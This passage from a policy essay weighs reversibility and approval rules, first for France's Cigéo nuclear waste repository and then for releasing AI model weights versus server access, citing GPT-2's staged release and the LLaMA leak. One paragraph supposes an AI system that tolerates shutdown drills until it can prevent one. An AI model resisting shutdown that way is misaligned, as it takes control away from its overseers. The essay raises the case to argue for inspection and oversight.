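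A favourable opinion doesn't authorize anything, and the government still has to decide on the decree. Amblard and Salmon thought it could do so in 2027. They expected the first radioactive packages around 2050, the first high-level waste only from 2080, and the site to operate until about 2150.

### Whether the promise wins consent too cheaply

Critics suspect, with some evidence, that the promise of reversibility serves mainly to make people accept the repository. A student inquiry at the École des Mines de Paris (2026) traced the pilot phase to a 2013 public debate in which people demanded reversibility that would work in practice. Some waste disposal specialists openly value reversibility because it lowers the risk that opposition will stop a repository.

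There are also doubts about how much the promise of reversibility guarantees. *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry into the safety and security of nuclear installations, noted frequent complaints that the reversibility was questionable and said that the project committed 10,000 generations. A hundred years of retrievability would cover about four of those generations.

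A group at the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) argued that courts have no objective criteria for deciding whether a repository is reversible, so the requirement is almost unenforceable. They cite an October 2023 case in which opponents challenged the law on behalf of future generations. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), upheld the law and counted reversibility among the safeguards for those generations. The court thus relied on partial reversibility to justify the ordinary procedure, though the Pau group thinks it examined the safeguards only lightly.

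The motive for promising retrievability doesn't show that the promise is empty. People who consent because they expect the waste to be retrievable get what they agreed to if someone really could retrieve it, which takes a proven technique, money and somewhere better to put the waste. Tests in the rock are meant to provide the technique. According to Anccli (2025), the association of local information committees around French nuclear sites, Andra must also report at the end of the pilot phase, with an opinion from the national review board.

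Funding for retrieval and a destination for the waste are harder to secure. The state puts the cost of Cigéo at €33.36 billion, and specialists expect that retrieving waste could cost as much as disposing of it, or more, so removing all of it could roughly double the total. Amblard and Salmon describe how France set aside the alternatives, including transmutation and long-term storage, so for now retrieved waste could only go to another temporary store.

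The critics are therefore right that the guarantee is weaker than the word "reversible" suggests. It still has some value, because during the pilot phase people could stop after placing a small share of the waste and remove those packages at a tolerable cost, and they could repair a faulty cell long after that. But it offers little protection to anyone who wants to empty the full repository in 2140.

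### Stricter approval at the points of closure

The French arrangement suggests a middle position, in which ordinary authority is enough for steps that leave the decision open, and special authorization is necessary for steps that sharply reduce the ability to go back. Drilling a test borehole would not require a supermajority. The stricter requirement would apply when the losing side stands to lose its chance to change course, and the people voting then would know much more than those who approved the borehole.

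In France, closure would require a law, which is harder to enact than a decree. But parliament can pass a law by a simple majority, so the vote on closure would not be special authorization in the full sense.

A more serious difficulty is that a late vote may come after the real decision. By 2150 engineers will have filled the repository, and hardly anybody will propose emptying it, so members of parliament will choose between sealing the tunnels and paying to keep them open. In practice the commitment may come at the end of the pilot phase, or even with the first contracts. An approving body would therefore have to ask which options each step physically removes and how much harder it makes refusing the next step.

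The result also depends on what happens if the special majority isn't reached. If closing a waste repository required a two-thirds vote, just over a third of parliament could keep the tunnels open indefinitely, and an open repository needs guards, unlike a sealed one. For waste, a supermajority requirement would make more sense before the first large shipments than before the final seal.

### Server access or released weights

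Suppose a company has trained a model that finds software flaws better than any open-weight model. It can sell access through its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. In the table of deployment steps, server access scored 8 out of 10 for reversibility and releasing the weights scored 1.

On the middle position, the company may give customers access to the model on its servers under ordinary law. If customers misuse the model, the company can close their accounts, add safeguards or withdraw it. Meanwhile, software makers can use the model to find and repair flaws in their products. Publishing the weights would need special authorization, because nobody could take them back. The approving body would ask what the model can do, how many of the likely targets have been repaired, and how soon an equally capable open-weight model would appear anyway.

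If one developer withholds a model, another may release a comparable one in about three months, going by the lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. A release now would then close the window only three months early, which seems to make special authorization less important. But every developer can say this about the others. If they all act on it, the first release happens without anyone's approval, and their expectation that someone would release the model comes true because they held it. An authority that covered every developer could reject this excuse, but a single country's authority would be in a weaker position to do so.

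OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It published the weights of a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Each release was irreversible, but between releases OpenAI watched for misuse while still withholding the larger versions. OpenAI alone decided whether to continue, though it didn't control how long it had to decide, because two other researchers published their own replication of the full-sized model in August.

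Server access is not fully reversible either. Other companies can train their own models on the answers they buy, a practice called distillation, and those models remain after the developer closes its servers. If the answers alone were enough to pass on a dangerous ability, the decision to sell access would become irreversible with the first sale. Limits on how much each customer can ask would help keep that decision reversible, so the case for leaving it to ordinary authority depends on the developer having such limits.

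### Who decides where the closing point is

The developer usually knows the most about a step but has an interest in calling it reversible, while opponents have an interest in calling every step a point of closure. A legislature can avoid some of these disputes by listing the points of closure in advance, as French law does with the end of the pilot phase and the final closure. A list for other technologies might include publishing the weights of models above a certain capability, releasing organisms that spread, and giving a machine authority that nobody can overrule.

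No list will be complete, so for steps not on it, the developer could be required to state beforehand who could reverse them, for how long and at what cost, and then demonstrate the reversal on a small scale. An independent body would check the demonstration. These requirements would also give courts the kind of criteria that the Pau group found missing in France.

The body would sometimes miss a closing point and sometimes delay a harmless step. If missing a closing point does 20 times as much harm as delaying a harmless step, the body should demand special authorization whenever it thinks the chance of closure is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If delay is harmful enough to reduce the ratio to 4, the threshold rises to 20%.

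Demonstrations that a system can be switched off are least useful when the system might resist, since it could allow every drill until it was able to prevent one. If it gained that ability during internal use, only inspectors inside the company, or a requirement to report such models before using them, would give an authority the chance to act in time.

Sometimes people recognize only afterwards which step made a decision irreversible. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its model LLaMA with researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files publicly. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it couldn't recover them all. The private sharing had looked like a controlled step, but it was the irreversible one.

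Once that has happened, it is too late to authorize the step. A government can punish the developer, compensate victims and help possible targets protect themselves. It shouldn't approve the step retrospectively just because nobody can undo it. That would give other developers a reason to act without seeking authorization. It can still require special authorization for the next step. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how it had assessed the risks of LLaMA. In July the company published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, on its own authority.
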